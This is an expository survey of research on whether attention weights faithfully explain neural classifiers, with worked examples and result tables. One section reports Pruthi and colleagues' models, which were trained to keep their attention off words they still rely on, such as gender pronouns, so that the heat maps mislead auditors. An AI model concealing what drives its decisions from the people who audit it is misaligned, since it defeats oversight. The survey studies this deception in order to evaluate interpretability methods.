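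A rough count of unknowns and equations gives a better idea of how strong the objection is. For 512 tokens, keys of size 64 leave 64 × (2 × 512 − 1 − 64) = 61,376 numbers free to shape the attention patterns. Keeping the head's output unchanged at every position imposes 512 × 64 = 32,768 equations, so about 28,600 degrees of freedom remain. Without the limit on rank there would be 512 × 447, or about 229,000. On this count, the queries and keys rule out seven eighths of the freedom that Brunner's argument allows, but still leave a large family of alternatives. With keys of size 32 there would be only 31,712 free numbers, fewer than the equations, so there would normally be no continuous family of alternatives. The count supports, but doesn't prove, the claim by Bhardwaj and colleagues that smaller keys make the weights more identifiable. It also fits their admission that the weights in an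 ordinary transformer are still prone to being non-unique.

One proposed remedy is to shrink the keys. Another is to widen the value vectors from 64 numbers to 512 and add the heads' outputs instead of concatenating them. With the wider vectors, the attention weights were identifiable for IMDB texts of up to about 380 tokens. The limit was below 512 because some token vectors in longer texts are combinations of others.

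Neither remedy reduced accuracy. On IMDB the ordinary version with keys of size 64 scored 0.803, the wider version 0.877, and an ordinary version with keys of size 1 scored 0.884. With keys of size 1, a head can only rank words along a single scale, so a task on which this works best needs very little from attention. Results from these one-layer models, trained from scratch, don't show whether the same restriction would work on a task that needs elaborate attention.

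### Effective attention

Brunner and colleagues had proposed their own response, which changes the heat map and leaves the model alone. They split the weights into a part that has no effect on the head's output and a part at right angles to it, and keep only the second part:

$$a^{\perp} = a - \mathrm{proj}_{\mathrm{LN}(T)}\, a,$$

where $\mathrm{LN}(T)$ is the space of all changes $c$ with $cT = 0$. They call the result *effective attention*. In the three-word example it is (0.15, 0, −0.15) for all three patterns. The middle word drops out because its value is zero.

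They compared effective with raw attention in BERT on Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The two were identical up to 64 tokens, as the theorem implies, but beyond that their correlation fell as the text got longer. In effective attention, the large weights on BERT's separator marker in the middle layers disappeared, as did a sharp peak on punctuation in the last few layers. Kobayashi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the marker the following year.

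Effective attention is useful for finding attention weight that doesn't affect the output, but it is unique only because it discards the differences between patterns that produce the same output. If $o$ is the head's output, effective attention equals $oT^{+}$, where $T^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $T$ (a matrix that finds the smallest coefficients that reproduce a given output). It can be computed from the output and the vectors without the attention weights, so two patterns with the same output must have the same effective attention.

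### Efficient attention

Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, wanted a version of attention that is unique and can still be read as a set of proportions. They wanted uniqueness because, following the philosopher David Lewis, they hold that a factor faithfully explains a prediction if the factor is present and the prediction would have been different without it. If many attention patterns give the same prediction, then "had the weights been different, the prediction would have been different" is false, and the weights don't explain the prediction.

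This is the critics' premise 2. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter, Naim and Asher accept it. They don't count small numerical differences, and they grant that a film review with several favourable passages may harmlessly have several patterns that would suffice. But they think that a large and varied set of patterns generally leaves people wanting to know what the patterns have in common.

Their *efficient attention* is meant to be that common element. It removes only the part of a pattern that affects neither the output nor the sum of the weights, so the remaining weights still sum to one. For values of 1, 0 and −1, that part lies along (1, −2, 1), and the patterns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.3, 0.7, 0) and (0.65, 0, 0.35) all become about (0.48, 0.33, 0.18).

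Naim and Asher also claim to prove that efficient weights are never negative. The peaked pattern (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is a counterexample. Its component along (1, −2, 1) is (0.98 − 0.02 + 0.01) / 6, or about 0.162. Subtracting 0.162 × (1, −2, 1) leaves about (0.82, 0.33, −0.15). These weights sum to one and give the correct average of 0.97, but one of them is negative. In this example, a weight is negative whenever the average is above 2/3 or below −2/3.

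The proof is sound for two weights, but the induction fails. To get from $n$ weights to $n + 1$, Naim and Asher express the last weight in terms of the others and apply the result for $n$ weights to those others, which no longer satisfy its conditions. In the example above, removing the third word leaves weights of 0.82 and 0.33, which sum to 1.15 instead of 1. In the abstract of the version published at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence, Naim and Asher still maintain that efficient attention matrices are probability distributions. No other proof could establish this claim, because the three-word case meets every condition they state and contradicts it.

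A different definition could single out one pattern, the one with the smallest sum of squares among the non-negative patterns with the same output. For the peaked example, it is (0.97, 0.03, 0). Brunner and colleagues had already mentioned this option, along with the projection that Naim and Asher later adopted, but found such patterns hard to interpret because they mix weight that affects the output with weight that doesn't. In the three-word example, the efficient weights are the effective weights (0.15, 0, −0.15) plus one third for every word. Those thirds cancel out in the average, so the middle word gets a third of the shading even though it contributes nothing.

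Negative weights can make sense. Lu, Han and colleagues designed the attention layer in *ZeroS* to have them, and Brunner and colleagues suggest that the signs may be informative. But Naim and Asher reject effective attention largely because its weights can be negative, and the same objection applies to their own proposal.

Efficient attention is also unique only relative to the head's output. If two words have vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the output layer uses only the first coordinate, any split of the attention weight between them gives the same prediction. But each split gives a different averaged vector, and because the projection removes nothing here, each split also has a different efficient attention. The counterfactual about predictions that Naim and Asher wanted is therefore still false.

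They support their proposal with three experiments on Wiegreffe and Pinter's classifiers, using four of the datasets:

1. They replaced the raw weights with efficient ones. The predictions differed by 0.02 to 0.03 (root mean square), which they put down to calculation error. In exact arithmetic the difference would be zero, so this is rather a lot.
2. They compared the efficient attention of the original models with that of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversarial models, and describe the differences as negligible.
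3. They replaced every weight $\alpha$ with $1 - \alpha$ and found that both the efficient attention and the prediction changed.

The second experiment depends heavily on how one measures distance. In their appendix, Naim and Asher divide the length of the difference between two patterns by the sum of the patterns' lengths. On this scale the efficient patterns are 0.15 apart on AG News, 0.29 on SST, 0.33 on IMDB and 0.70 on hockey or baseball. For comparison, the raw patterns (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.7, 0) are 0.36 apart, and two patterns that each put all their weight on a different word are 0.71 apart. On hockey or baseball the adversarial model also predicts quite differently, so a gap is expected there, but on IMDB the predictions are close and the efficient patterns are not. The theorem doesn't imply that they should be, because it covers two patterns over the same vectors and each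 adversarial model has its own encoder.

The main text relies on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The reported average distances between the efficient versions of $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ range from 0.88 to 0.98. These are close to $1 - 2/n$ for a text of $n$ words (0.89 for 19 words, 0.99 for 179), which is the difference between the average weight in $\alpha$ and the average weight in $1 - \alpha$. So the measure probably compared only the sizes of the weights, not which words had them. If so, the distance between a pattern and a shuffled copy of it would be zero.

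Another problem with the third experiment is that no softmax can produce its weights, $1 - \alpha$. In a 19-word sentence they sum to 18, while softmax weights sum to 1. A change in the prediction after multiplying the total weight by 18 is therefore weak evidence about alternatives that attention could produce.

Even with these faults repaired, efficient attention would give up the best argument for showing attention weights, which is that the raw weights are what the model multiplied its vectors by. The efficient weights would produce the same output, but the model didn't use them. Naim and Asher reply that substituting them gives a strongly equivalent model, but the rival patterns in this dispute already produce equivalent outputs. They also report that efficient weights tend to be rather uniform, and a heat map that shades every word about the same wouldn't help a reader much, even if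 it were unique.

### Encoder vectors that are nearly alike

In the recurrent classifiers of the 2019 debate, the hidden vectors may be the main problem. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, argue that an LSTM makes the vectors at different positions so similar that it hardly matters which ones the model averages. If the three words had values of 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, moving all the weight from the first to the last would lower the average by only 0.2 and, with a logistic output, the probability from 0.89 to 0.87. As before, the weights are identifiable up to the direction (1, −2, 1), but here even changes in other directions have little effect on the output.

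To measure the similarity, they use *conicity*, the average cosine between each hidden vector and the mean of all of them:

$$\mathrm{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \cos(h_t, \bar h), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} h_t.$$

Conicity is 1 if all the vectors point the same way. Across the tasks tested, LSTM vectors had conicities between 0.43 and 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions.

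Mohankumar and colleagues tried two remedies. The *orthogonal LSTM* subtracts from each new hidden vector its component along the mean of the earlier ones. The *diversity LSTM* keeps the ordinary cell but adds a penalty proportional to conicity during training. The table also includes a classifier with attention that processes each word on its own.

| Task | Conicity, ordinary LSTM | Conicity, diversity LSTM | Accuracy (%), ordinary LSTM | Accuracy (%), diversity LSTM | Accuracy (%), no context |
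|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 81.8 | 80.0 | 80.1 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 89.5 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.08 | 92.3 | 92.0 | 85.4 |
| Drug-reaction tweets | 0.77 | 0.24 | 87.0 | 87.0 | 80.6 |
| Language inference (SNLI) | 0.56 | 0.12 | 78.2 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.56 | 0.07 | 99.1 | 100.0 | 42.0 |
| CNN questions | 0.45 | 0.06 | 63.1 | 58.2 | 37.4 |

Accuracy mostly held up, and it suffered most on the CNN questions. When Mohankumar and colleagues repeated Jain and Wallace's shuffling test, the ordinary LSTM's predictions changed little on several datasets, while the predictions of both modified versions changed significantly. The heat maps also became more sensible. On Yelp reviews, punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens. The ordinary LSTM put 28.6% of its attention there, and the diversity LSTM put 3.1%.

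Agreement with gradients improved on almost every task, though on SNLI it fell from 0.58 to 0.51. These are Pearson correlations, which depend mostly on the large values. By this measure, even the ordinary LSTM reaches 0.80 on IMDB, where Jain and Wallace reported a Kendall's $\tau$ of 0.37 for their BiLSTM. This somewhat supports the objection that unimportant words lowered their correlations.

This is the strongest evidence that one architecture caused much of the problem. The encoder's task and the form of attention stayed the same, and changing the hidden vectors was enough to make shuffling the attention weights affect the predictions. This result doesn't show that only one attention pattern fits each of the modified models' predictions, because shuffling is a much weaker test than an adversarial search.

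Changing the attention can change the prediction if the vectors differ in the directions that the output layer uses, and vectors with high conicity can still differ in those directions. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but an output layer that multiplies the second coordinate by 5 and ignores the first would give them probabilities of 0.993 and 0.007. Such a difference may be why attention to the telling words in a diabetic patient's record mattered so much to Jain and Wallace's classifier, although Mohankumar and colleagues found a higher conicity for diabetes than for most of their tasks.

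### An output layer that saturates

The logistic function is steep in the middle and almost flat at both ends. When the predicted probability is $p$, a small change in the weighted sum changes the prediction by $p(1-p)$ times as much. This factor is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$ but only about 0.01 at $p = 0.99$.

Suppose the three words push towards "positive" by 2, 0 and −2. Moving all the weight from the first word to the last lowers the probability from 0.88 to 0.12. If the pushes are 10, 8 and 6, the words differ by just as much, but the same move only lowers the probability from 0.99995 to 0.9975. Every possible attention pattern then gives a prediction within Jain and Wallace's tolerance of 0.01. An adversarial search would succeed on this input whatever the encoder and the scoring function were like.

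Saturation affects every test that judges an explanation by how much a probability changes, including tests that delete words, so it isn't a fault of attention or of any particular encoder. The remedy is to measure the change in the logit, as Madsen and colleagues do in their definition of faithfulness, although a user who only cares about the predicted label may reasonably be satisfied with the probability.

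Saturation also can't account for all of the 2019 evidence. It can explain why shuffling and adversarial patterns changed confident predictions so little, but not why ranking words by attention weight gave a different order from ranking them by gradient. In a two-class model, saturation multiplies every word's gradient by the same factor $p(1-p)$, so the gradient ranking stays the same.

### Tasks that do not need attention

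Wiegreffe and Pinter's uniform-weights test had already identified tasks on which learned attention adds almost nothing. On such tasks training also gives the scoring function little to learn from. If $p_t$ is the push of word $t$ and $S$ the weighted sum, raising the score $s_t$ slightly changes the sum at the rate

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial s_t} = \alpha_t\,(p_t - S).$$

When every word's vector already encodes the prediction, each $p_t$ is close to $S$ and the rate is close to zero, so the loss differs little between attention patterns. An encoder that spreads this information over all positions therefore makes the weights unimportant and leaves them only partly trained. This would be consistent with the heavy weight on punctuation in Yelp reviews. Partial training isn't inevitable, however, since attention on SST was stable across training runs even though it barely improved the score.

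Naim and Asher concede that attention may have no causal role in a task that needs little context. But a recurrent classifier can need context without needing attention, because the LSTM supplies the context before the attention layer selects from it. In the table, the classifier without context loses about a point on IMDB, but it drops from 99.1% to 42.0% on the one-fact bAbI questions, because "garden" is the answer only if Sandra went there. On question answering, Mohankumar and colleagues found that erasing the most attended vectors quickly changed the ordinary LSTM's decision, because the model attends to the answer words themselves.

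A long review is repetitive whichever encoder is used, so results on this kind of task aren't evidence against attention or a particular architecture. But sentiment and topic classification, which supplied most of the evidence in 2019, were poor tasks for testing whether attention explains anything when a model depends on it.

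## Whether other models with the same predictions count as evidence

Alternatives to an attention pattern are easy to produce. Which claim an alternative counts against depends on whether the experimenter changed the attention weights, trained a new model, or only described the original model differently.

### Three ranges of alternatives

The narrowest range of alternatives consists of other attention weights for one input in one model, such as Jain and Wallace's shuffled and adversarial patterns. If the prediction stays the same, the model didn't need its original weights to make it. This refutes an explanation that claimed those weights were needed for that prediction, but not a record of which weights the model used. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) repeats the defenders' objection that the model never produces the inserted weights.

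A wider set of alternatives includes other models that make the same predictions as the original on a whole dataset, such as the adversary that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained. An experimenter can use such a model to refute a general rule for reading attention, such as the rule that a classifier doesn't use a word to which it gives almost no weight. To refute that rule, the experimenter must know from another source which words the new model uses. The new model provides little evidence about the original's heat map unless one accepts the model assumption, that equal predictions imply equal reasoning.

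Finally, someone can explain the same model and weights in another way. In the toy review "superb funny film", "film" ranks second by attention weight but last by contribution to the sum. Both rankings are correct, so the contributions refute only the claim that the heat map is a complete account of what each word did.

### Models trained to hide the words they use

Pruthi and colleagues trained classifiers to keep their attention off a list of forbidden words while still using those words. Let $m$ be a vector with a 1 at each forbidden word and a 0 elsewhere, so that $\alpha^\top m$ is the total attention on forbidden words. Training minimises the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

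$$\mathcal{R} = -\lambda \log(1 - \alpha^\top m).$$

The penalty is 4.6λ if the forbidden words have 99% of the attention, 0.69λ if they have half, and 0.01λ if they have 1%. Unlike Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, the model learns from the correct labels and can distribute the rest of its attention among any other words.

The four classification tasks all need the forbidden words for high accuracy:

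- Telling surgeons from physicians by their biographies, with words that reveal gender forbidden. Pruthi and colleagues removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to make gender more useful.
- Naming the gender of a person in a Wikipedia biography, with pronouns forbidden. The pronouns alone determine the labels.
- Judging a film review that has an unrelated Wikipedia sentence attached, with the entire review forbidden.
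- Predicting admission to graduate school from a reference letter, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden.

The table gives percentages for λ = 0.1. For BERT, the attention shown is from the head with the most attention on the forbidden words.

| Task and model | Accuracy without the words | Ordinary model: accuracy | Ordinary model: attention on the words | Penalised model: accuracy | Penalised model: attention on the words |
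|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation, BiLSTM | 93.3 | 96.4 | 50.3 | 96.4 | 0.08 |
| Occupation, BERT | 95.0 | 97.2 | 99.7 | 97.1 | under 0.001 |
| Gender, BiLSTM | 63.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 100 | under 0.001 |
| Gender, BERT | 72.8 | 100 | 99.7 | 99.9 | under 0.001 |
| Film reviews, BiLSTM | 49.1 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 60.6 | 0.04 |
| Film reviews, BERT | 50.4 | 90.8 | 96.2 | 90.7 | under 0.01 |
| Letters, BiLSTM | 74.7 | 77.5 | 4.9 | 76.9 | 3.9 |
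| Letters, BERT | 68.2 | 74.7 | 28.9 | 76.7 | 0.6 |

The gender task is the clearest case. Without the pronouns, a BiLSTM gets 63.3% right, so one that gets 100% right must be using them, yet its heat map leaves them blank. Pruthi and colleagues name the film reviews as their only exception, because the BiLSTM lost a lot of accuracy there. The BiLSTM for letters looks like another exception. When they raised λ to 1, its attention to the rankings almost vanished, but its accuracy fell to 74.2%, slightly below what it achieves without the rankings, so it may have stopped using them, in which case its heat map was right.

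The models used the words despite giving them little attention, in at least two ways. The BiLSTM moved the information to neighbouring positions before the attention layer. When Pruthi and colleagues set the weights on the pronouns to zero after training, it still identified the gender in over 99% of cases. A simpler model that attends directly to word vectors can't move information between positions, and its accuracy fell to about 50% in the same test. Its vectors for the pronouns had become much longer, which offset their small weights. Multiplying each weight by the length of its vector should therefore reveal the use of the pronouns in the simpler model but not in the BiLSTM.

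Similar manipulation worked on tasks that turn one sequence into another. To reverse a list, a network must copy a particular input token at each step, and the ordinary network put 94.1% of its attention on that token. With the penalty at λ = 1, that share fell to 0.01%, but accuracy was still 99.8%. Depending on the random seed, some manipulated networks attended one or two positions away from the right token, and others put all their attention on the first position. Attention was harder to manipulate in English-to-German translation. Reducing the attention on the aligned words from 20.6% to 1.1% lowered the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 24.4 to 20.6.

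Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students heat maps from three BiLSTM occupation classifiers, with 50 examples from each. All three models were about 96% accurate and relied on gender. The students thought gender had influenced 66% of the ordinary model's predictions, but none of those made by the penalised model or by a model trained with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method. When asked whether the highlighted words captured what drove the predictions, they gave the ordinary model 3.00 out of 4, the penalised model 2.67 and the Wiegreffe–Pinter model 1.00. The Wiegreffe–Pinter model usually put all its attention on one uninformative word, whereas the penalised model still highlighted words like "medicine". Three people is a very small sample, but they agreed with each other almost perfectly.

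### Does a deceptive model say anything about an honest one?

Models trained to mislead are rather weak evidence about models trained normally. The misleading models were trained with a penalty that pushed their attention elsewhere, which ordinary training doesn't do. In these experiments, the ordinary models mostly attended to the right words. Gender words make up 6.5% of the text in the occupation task but got 50.3% of the ordinary BiLSTM's attention, so an auditor who looked at its heat maps would probably have noticed the problem.

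But an auditor often has to rely on the developer's account of how a model was trained. A developer who offers heat maps as proof that a model ignores gender is assuming that the model doesn't use unshaded words, which Pruthi and colleagues have refuted. Both ways of hiding words can also occur without bad intent, since ordinary encoders mix words and produce vectors of unequal length. So pale shading doesn't show that a model ignores a word, though dark shading in an ordinary model may still suggest which words to investigate.

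### Different attention after ordinary training

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids the problem of motive, because nobody trained its models to mislead. It uses sequences of balanced brackets, in which "[()]" is allowed and "([)]" is not. A program would normally parse these with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open. The last entry determines which closing bracket may come next, so the interpretable pattern would be attention to the last unmatched opening bracket.

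Their theorem concerns transformers with two layers, where the first layer passes on only each bracket's type and depth. Let $s(b, q)$ be the score, before the softmax, that closing bracket $q$ gives to an earlier bracket $b$. Under mild technical conditions, the model can predict optimally at every length only if each matching pair of an opening bracket $o$ and a closing bracket $c$ satisfies

$$s(o, q) - s(c, q) = s(o, q') - s(c, q')$$

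for any two closing brackets $q$ and $q'$ that leave an outer bracket open. They also show that models that meet this *balance condition* can predict optimally, given suitable value vectors and later layers.

A matched pair of brackets is irrelevant to what comes next, so its two contributions must cancel. If the opening bracket has a weight of 0.2 and its partner 0.1, the partner's value vector must be −2 times the opening bracket's. From another position, the weights might be 0.06 and 0.03, which also cancel because the ratio is the same. Wen and colleagues prove that cancellation is necessary by inserting the same pair repeatedly. Any remainder would grow with each insertion and eventually obscure the information about the last unmatched bracket.

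The condition fixes the ratio of weights within a pair but hardly restricts how attention is spread across pairs. Even uniform attention satisfies it. If every opening bracket contributes a vector $v$ and its closing bracket contributes $-v$, the round brackets in "[()" cancel and only "[" remains. Wen and colleagues trained models with uniform attention and got over 99% accuracy.

The claim that uniform attention violates faithfulness because it reflects none of the task's structure seems wrong if faithfulness concerns the model's process. An evenly shaded attention map accurately shows a head that weights all brackets equally. It doesn't show how the model parses them, because the value vectors and later layers do the parsing.

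Standard training also produced varied attention. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head models from 40 random starting points, and all were at least 97% accurate on sequences like those in training. On one sequence of 16 brackets, the average squared difference between two models' attention patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. Most of the patterns didn't look like a stack. When the first layer passed on only type and depth, in one particular encoding, the difference fell to 0.24, so models trained on a task that permits varied attention don't always vary this much.

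These models agree on short sequences, but many did badly on sequences of 400 to 500 brackets, so some of the variation in their attention may come from different imperfect shortcuts. Models that disagree on long inputs also don't test the model assumption, which requires agreement on every input. The theorem does test it, because it allows attention to differ between models that predict optimally at every length.

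*Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) compares GPT-2 small with five language models that share its architecture and differ from each other only in random seed. The models complete sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary", and all six are at least 98.9% accurate. No pair of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads is enough for the task, but in each of the other five models exactly one pair is enough. So the smallest sufficient set of heads can be unique within a model and still differ between models with nearly the same behaviour.

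### Changing the training so that attention matters

Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, accept that every text has infinitely many alternative attention patterns. They count a pattern that moves weight among relevant words as another plausible explanation, and object only to patterns that highlight irrelevant words. In their summary of the dispute, critics showed that these bad patterns can leave the prediction unchanged, and defenders replied that training seldom arrives at them. But Tutek and Šnajder let a human reader decide which words are relevant, so their standard for a faithful pattern is closer to plausibility.

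Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building interpretable models instead of explaining opaque ones. According to Tutek and Šnajder, she holds that if even a small share of a model's explanations are bad, the rest can't be trusted. They contrast this with Zachary Lipton's more forgiving position that a model may still deserve trust if people would make the same mistakes.

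Rudin's point is persuasive when we can't tell the bad explanations from the good ones, and even more persuasive when the errors aren't random. In Pruthi and colleagues' models, for example, the heat maps fail on the words an auditor is looking for. But an unreliable heat map can still be useful if its errors are rare, random and do little harm.

Tutek and Šnajder suspected that attention goes wrong in recurrent classifiers because nothing in training rewards the hidden vector $h_t$ for keeping information about its own word. They tried several remedies, including these two:

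- *Tying* adds a penalty for the distance between each hidden vector and its word vector $e_t$, namely $\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_t \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$ for a text of $T$ words, where δ sets the strength.
- *Masked-word training* hides 15% of the words and makes the same encoder predict them, alongside the classification task.

They then shuffled the attention weights of the trained models. The table gives F1 scores in per cent for one of their two scoring functions and, in brackets, how much shuffling lowered them.

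| Task | Ordinary training | Tying | Masked-word training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 (−5.0) | 83.5 (−18.0) | 82.8 (−15.6) |
| World or business news | 95.9 (−3.9) | 95.0 (−14.6) | 95.2 (−6.6) |
| Hockey or baseball | 90.9 (−14.1) | 91.4 (−43.2) | 91.5 (−66.0) |
| IMDB | 88.3 (−13.4) | 87.1 (−43.3) | 87.5 (−26.5) |
| Anemia | 92.4 (−22.4) | 91.3 (−27.6) | 89.7 (−37.7) |

Both remedies lowered accuracy only slightly and made the predictions depend more on where the attention was. Tying had the same effect with the other scoring function, but masked-word training with that function made predictions on SST and IMDB slightly less sensitive to shuffling. Diabetes isn't in the table because every change to the weights reduced the F1 score to zero, even with ordinary training, again probably because a few words decide the diagnosis.

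To find out why the ordinary models were so insensitive to changes in attention, the researchers calculated what each model would predict with all its attention on a single position. In the ordinary news classifier, the predicted class gets an average probability of 0.887 across positions, so the model could attend to almost any word and still make the same prediction. Tying lowers this average to 0.615, because the vectors of neutral words no longer encode the predicted class.

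The same experiments show a risk in using one model to learn about another. Wiegreffe and Pinter had set aside the hockey-or-baseball task as one that doesn't need attention, because a separate classifier trained with uniform weights did well on it. Tutek and Šnajder put uniform weights into a classifier that had already learned to use attention, and its F1 score fell by 9.8 or 35.2 points, depending on the scoring function. That classifier apparently did depend on its attention. Part of the drop may have occurred because the classifier wasn't trained with uniform weights, but the drop is still better evidence about that classifier than the success of a different one.

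Tutek and Šnajder also repeated the trained-adversary experiment. Their masked-word models were generally harder to imitate with different attention, but they draw few conclusions from this. An adversary that must copy the original's mistakes probably has to learn similar patterns from the data. And without knowing which words are relevant, nobody can tell whether its different attention is a good or bad alternative.

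They regard sensitivity to the weights as a point in favour of interpretability, because fewer patterns of weights then fit the prediction. This is reasonable as long as the weights also fall on words that the model uses, which shuffling the weights can't establish alone. They call their methods "by no means" foolproof. In preliminary tests, ordinary models also became less sensitive as they got deeper. On IMDB, the drop in performance from shuffling shrank from 13.4 points with one LSTM layer to 1.4 with three.

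### Many accounts of one fixed network

The last range of alternatives requires no retraining. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted the explanations that fit each of their tiny networks. They study mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover the algorithm a network computes and locate it among the network's parts. Their networks contain no attention, but the question about uniqueness is the same.

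Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They searched in both directions:

1. They listed the *circuits*, subsets of neurons and connections, and kept those that compute XOR perfectly on their own. For each, they looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates. They found 85 circuits, with an average of 535.8 readings each.
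2. They took two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that could carry the intermediate steps. To test a match, they copied the neurons' values from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked that the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different placements altogether.

These numbers overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues print all 24 readings of one circuit from a similar network. In some, a neuron computes the OR of two earlier neurons, and in others it copies the first of the two. The first is a NAND (0 only if both inputs are 1) and the second is a NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0). These readings would differ only if the NAND were 0 and the NOR were 1, which no input can produce. Other readings use a different activation threshold between 0 and 1, so the same neuron counts as a NAND or a NOR depending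 on the threshold.

Two circuits can each be sufficient without contradicting each other. They conflict only if someone calls one of them *the* circuit, which Méloux and colleagues show researchers often do. The two algorithms are a more serious problem because both passed a test that changes the network's internal values, a much stricter test than comparing outputs.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements rose from 8 to 3,700. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the numbers, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues admit that toy networks differ drastically from language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show that it will.

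*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that explanations remain non-unique in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternative circuits are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. A saturated output layer has the opposite effect for attention, because it makes confident predictions the easiest to preserve.

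Some of the variation between circuits comes from the search rather than the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), circuits found in the same model from resampled data overlapped by 0.561 on average, where 1 means identical. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that another search method gives more stable circuits that reproduce the model's behaviour about as well. If two researchers find different circuits, both may be real alternatives, or one researcher may have had an unlucky sample.

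Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. On a pragmatic view, an explanation need only predict what the network will do and let people control it, and several explanations can do that. Physicists likewise accept both the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different entities but predict the same results. People who want uniqueness for the sake of understanding need stricter tests. Choosing the smallest circuit isn't enough, since a rival may have only one more neuron. One stricter test would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states, including those in the parts it leaves out.

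The pragmatic view is enough for many purposes, but only if the remaining explanations agree on the question being asked. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier uses gender doesn't need to choose among a hundred circuits if gender words feed into all of them. But if gender words feed into only half, the auditor doesn't yet have an answer, however well each circuit predicts the output.

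## Whether attention can be a cause when changing it changes nothing

Jain and Wallace inserted a different attention pattern, and the prediction stayed the same. This could count against the original heat map in two ways. The inserted pattern might be a rival explanation that fits the prediction equally well, or the result might show that the original pattern made no difference to the prediction and so didn't cause it. These objections are easy to confuse. The first has a simple answer, but whether the second succeeds depends on what causation requires.

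### A pattern that never occurred

Suppose a classifier that reads each word separately gets the review "dreadful awful film". "Dreadful" and "awful" each score −4, and "film" scores 0. The classifier gives the words attention weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, so the weighted sum is −3.8 and the probability that the review is positive is 0.02. Swapping the first two weights gives the same sum and the same probability.

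Even if the model would have made the same prediction with its attention weight on "awful", "the model put its weight on 'awful'" isn't a second explanation of the prediction, because the model didn't put its weight there. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, describe a forest fire that either lightning or an arsonist's match could start. If lightning strikes and nobody lights a match, the match doesn't explain the fire, even though it would have started one too. The philosopher James Woodward includes this requirement in his account of causal explanation. White and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, quote him as saying that what an explanation states about the cause must be true, or approximately so.

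A critic who drops the weights and reads the second heat map as claiming that "awful" mattered more than "dreadful" needs evidence about those words. Getting the same prediction doesn't provide it. If we delete "dreadful" and leave the other scores alone, "awful" and "film" get half the weight each and the probability rises to 0.12. If we delete "awful", it stays at 0.02. These effects match the order in the original heat map, which the alternative reverses.

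### The difference depends on the comparison

The claim that the original pattern made no difference is harder to dismiss. Whether it is true for this review depends on how the experimenter removes the attention weight from "dreadful", and there are several ways to do that.

| What happens to the weight on "dreadful" | Weights | Sum | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | −3.8 | 0.02 |
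| Most of it moves to "awful" | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | −3.8 | 0.02 |
| All three words get equal weight | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | −2.7 | 0.06 |
| It drops to zero and the rest scale up | (0, 0.5, 0.5) | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Most of it moves to "film" | (0.05, 0.05, 0.9) | −0.4 | 0.40 |
| It drops to zero and the rest stay put | (0, 0.05, 0.05) | −0.2 | 0.45 |

The attention made no difference compared with weight on "awful" and a large difference compared with weight on "film". Woodward's theory expects this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* defines the effect on $Y$ of a change in $X$ as the difference between two interventions in the same background circumstances $B$:

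$$Y_{\mathrm{do}(x),\,B} - Y_{\mathrm{do}(x'),\,B}.$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(x)$ means setting $X$ to the value $x$ instead of waiting for it to take that value. To calculate an effect, we have to choose $x'$ as well as $x$. If $x$ is the actual weights, the effect is 0 when $x'$ puts the weight on "awful" and −0.38 when $x'$ puts it on "film".

The other main tradition starts from David Lewis's 1973 theory, which Naim and Asher relied on when they required attention to be unique. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) summarizes the theory as saying that an event depends causally on another if it would have occurred with the other and would not have occurred without it. For attention, "without it" is vague, since infinitely many other patterns could replace the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that a conditional about interventions should hold for every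 intervention that fits its if-clause. On this reading, "if the weights had been different, the prediction would have been different" is true only if *every* other pattern changes the prediction, which is the invariance requirement.

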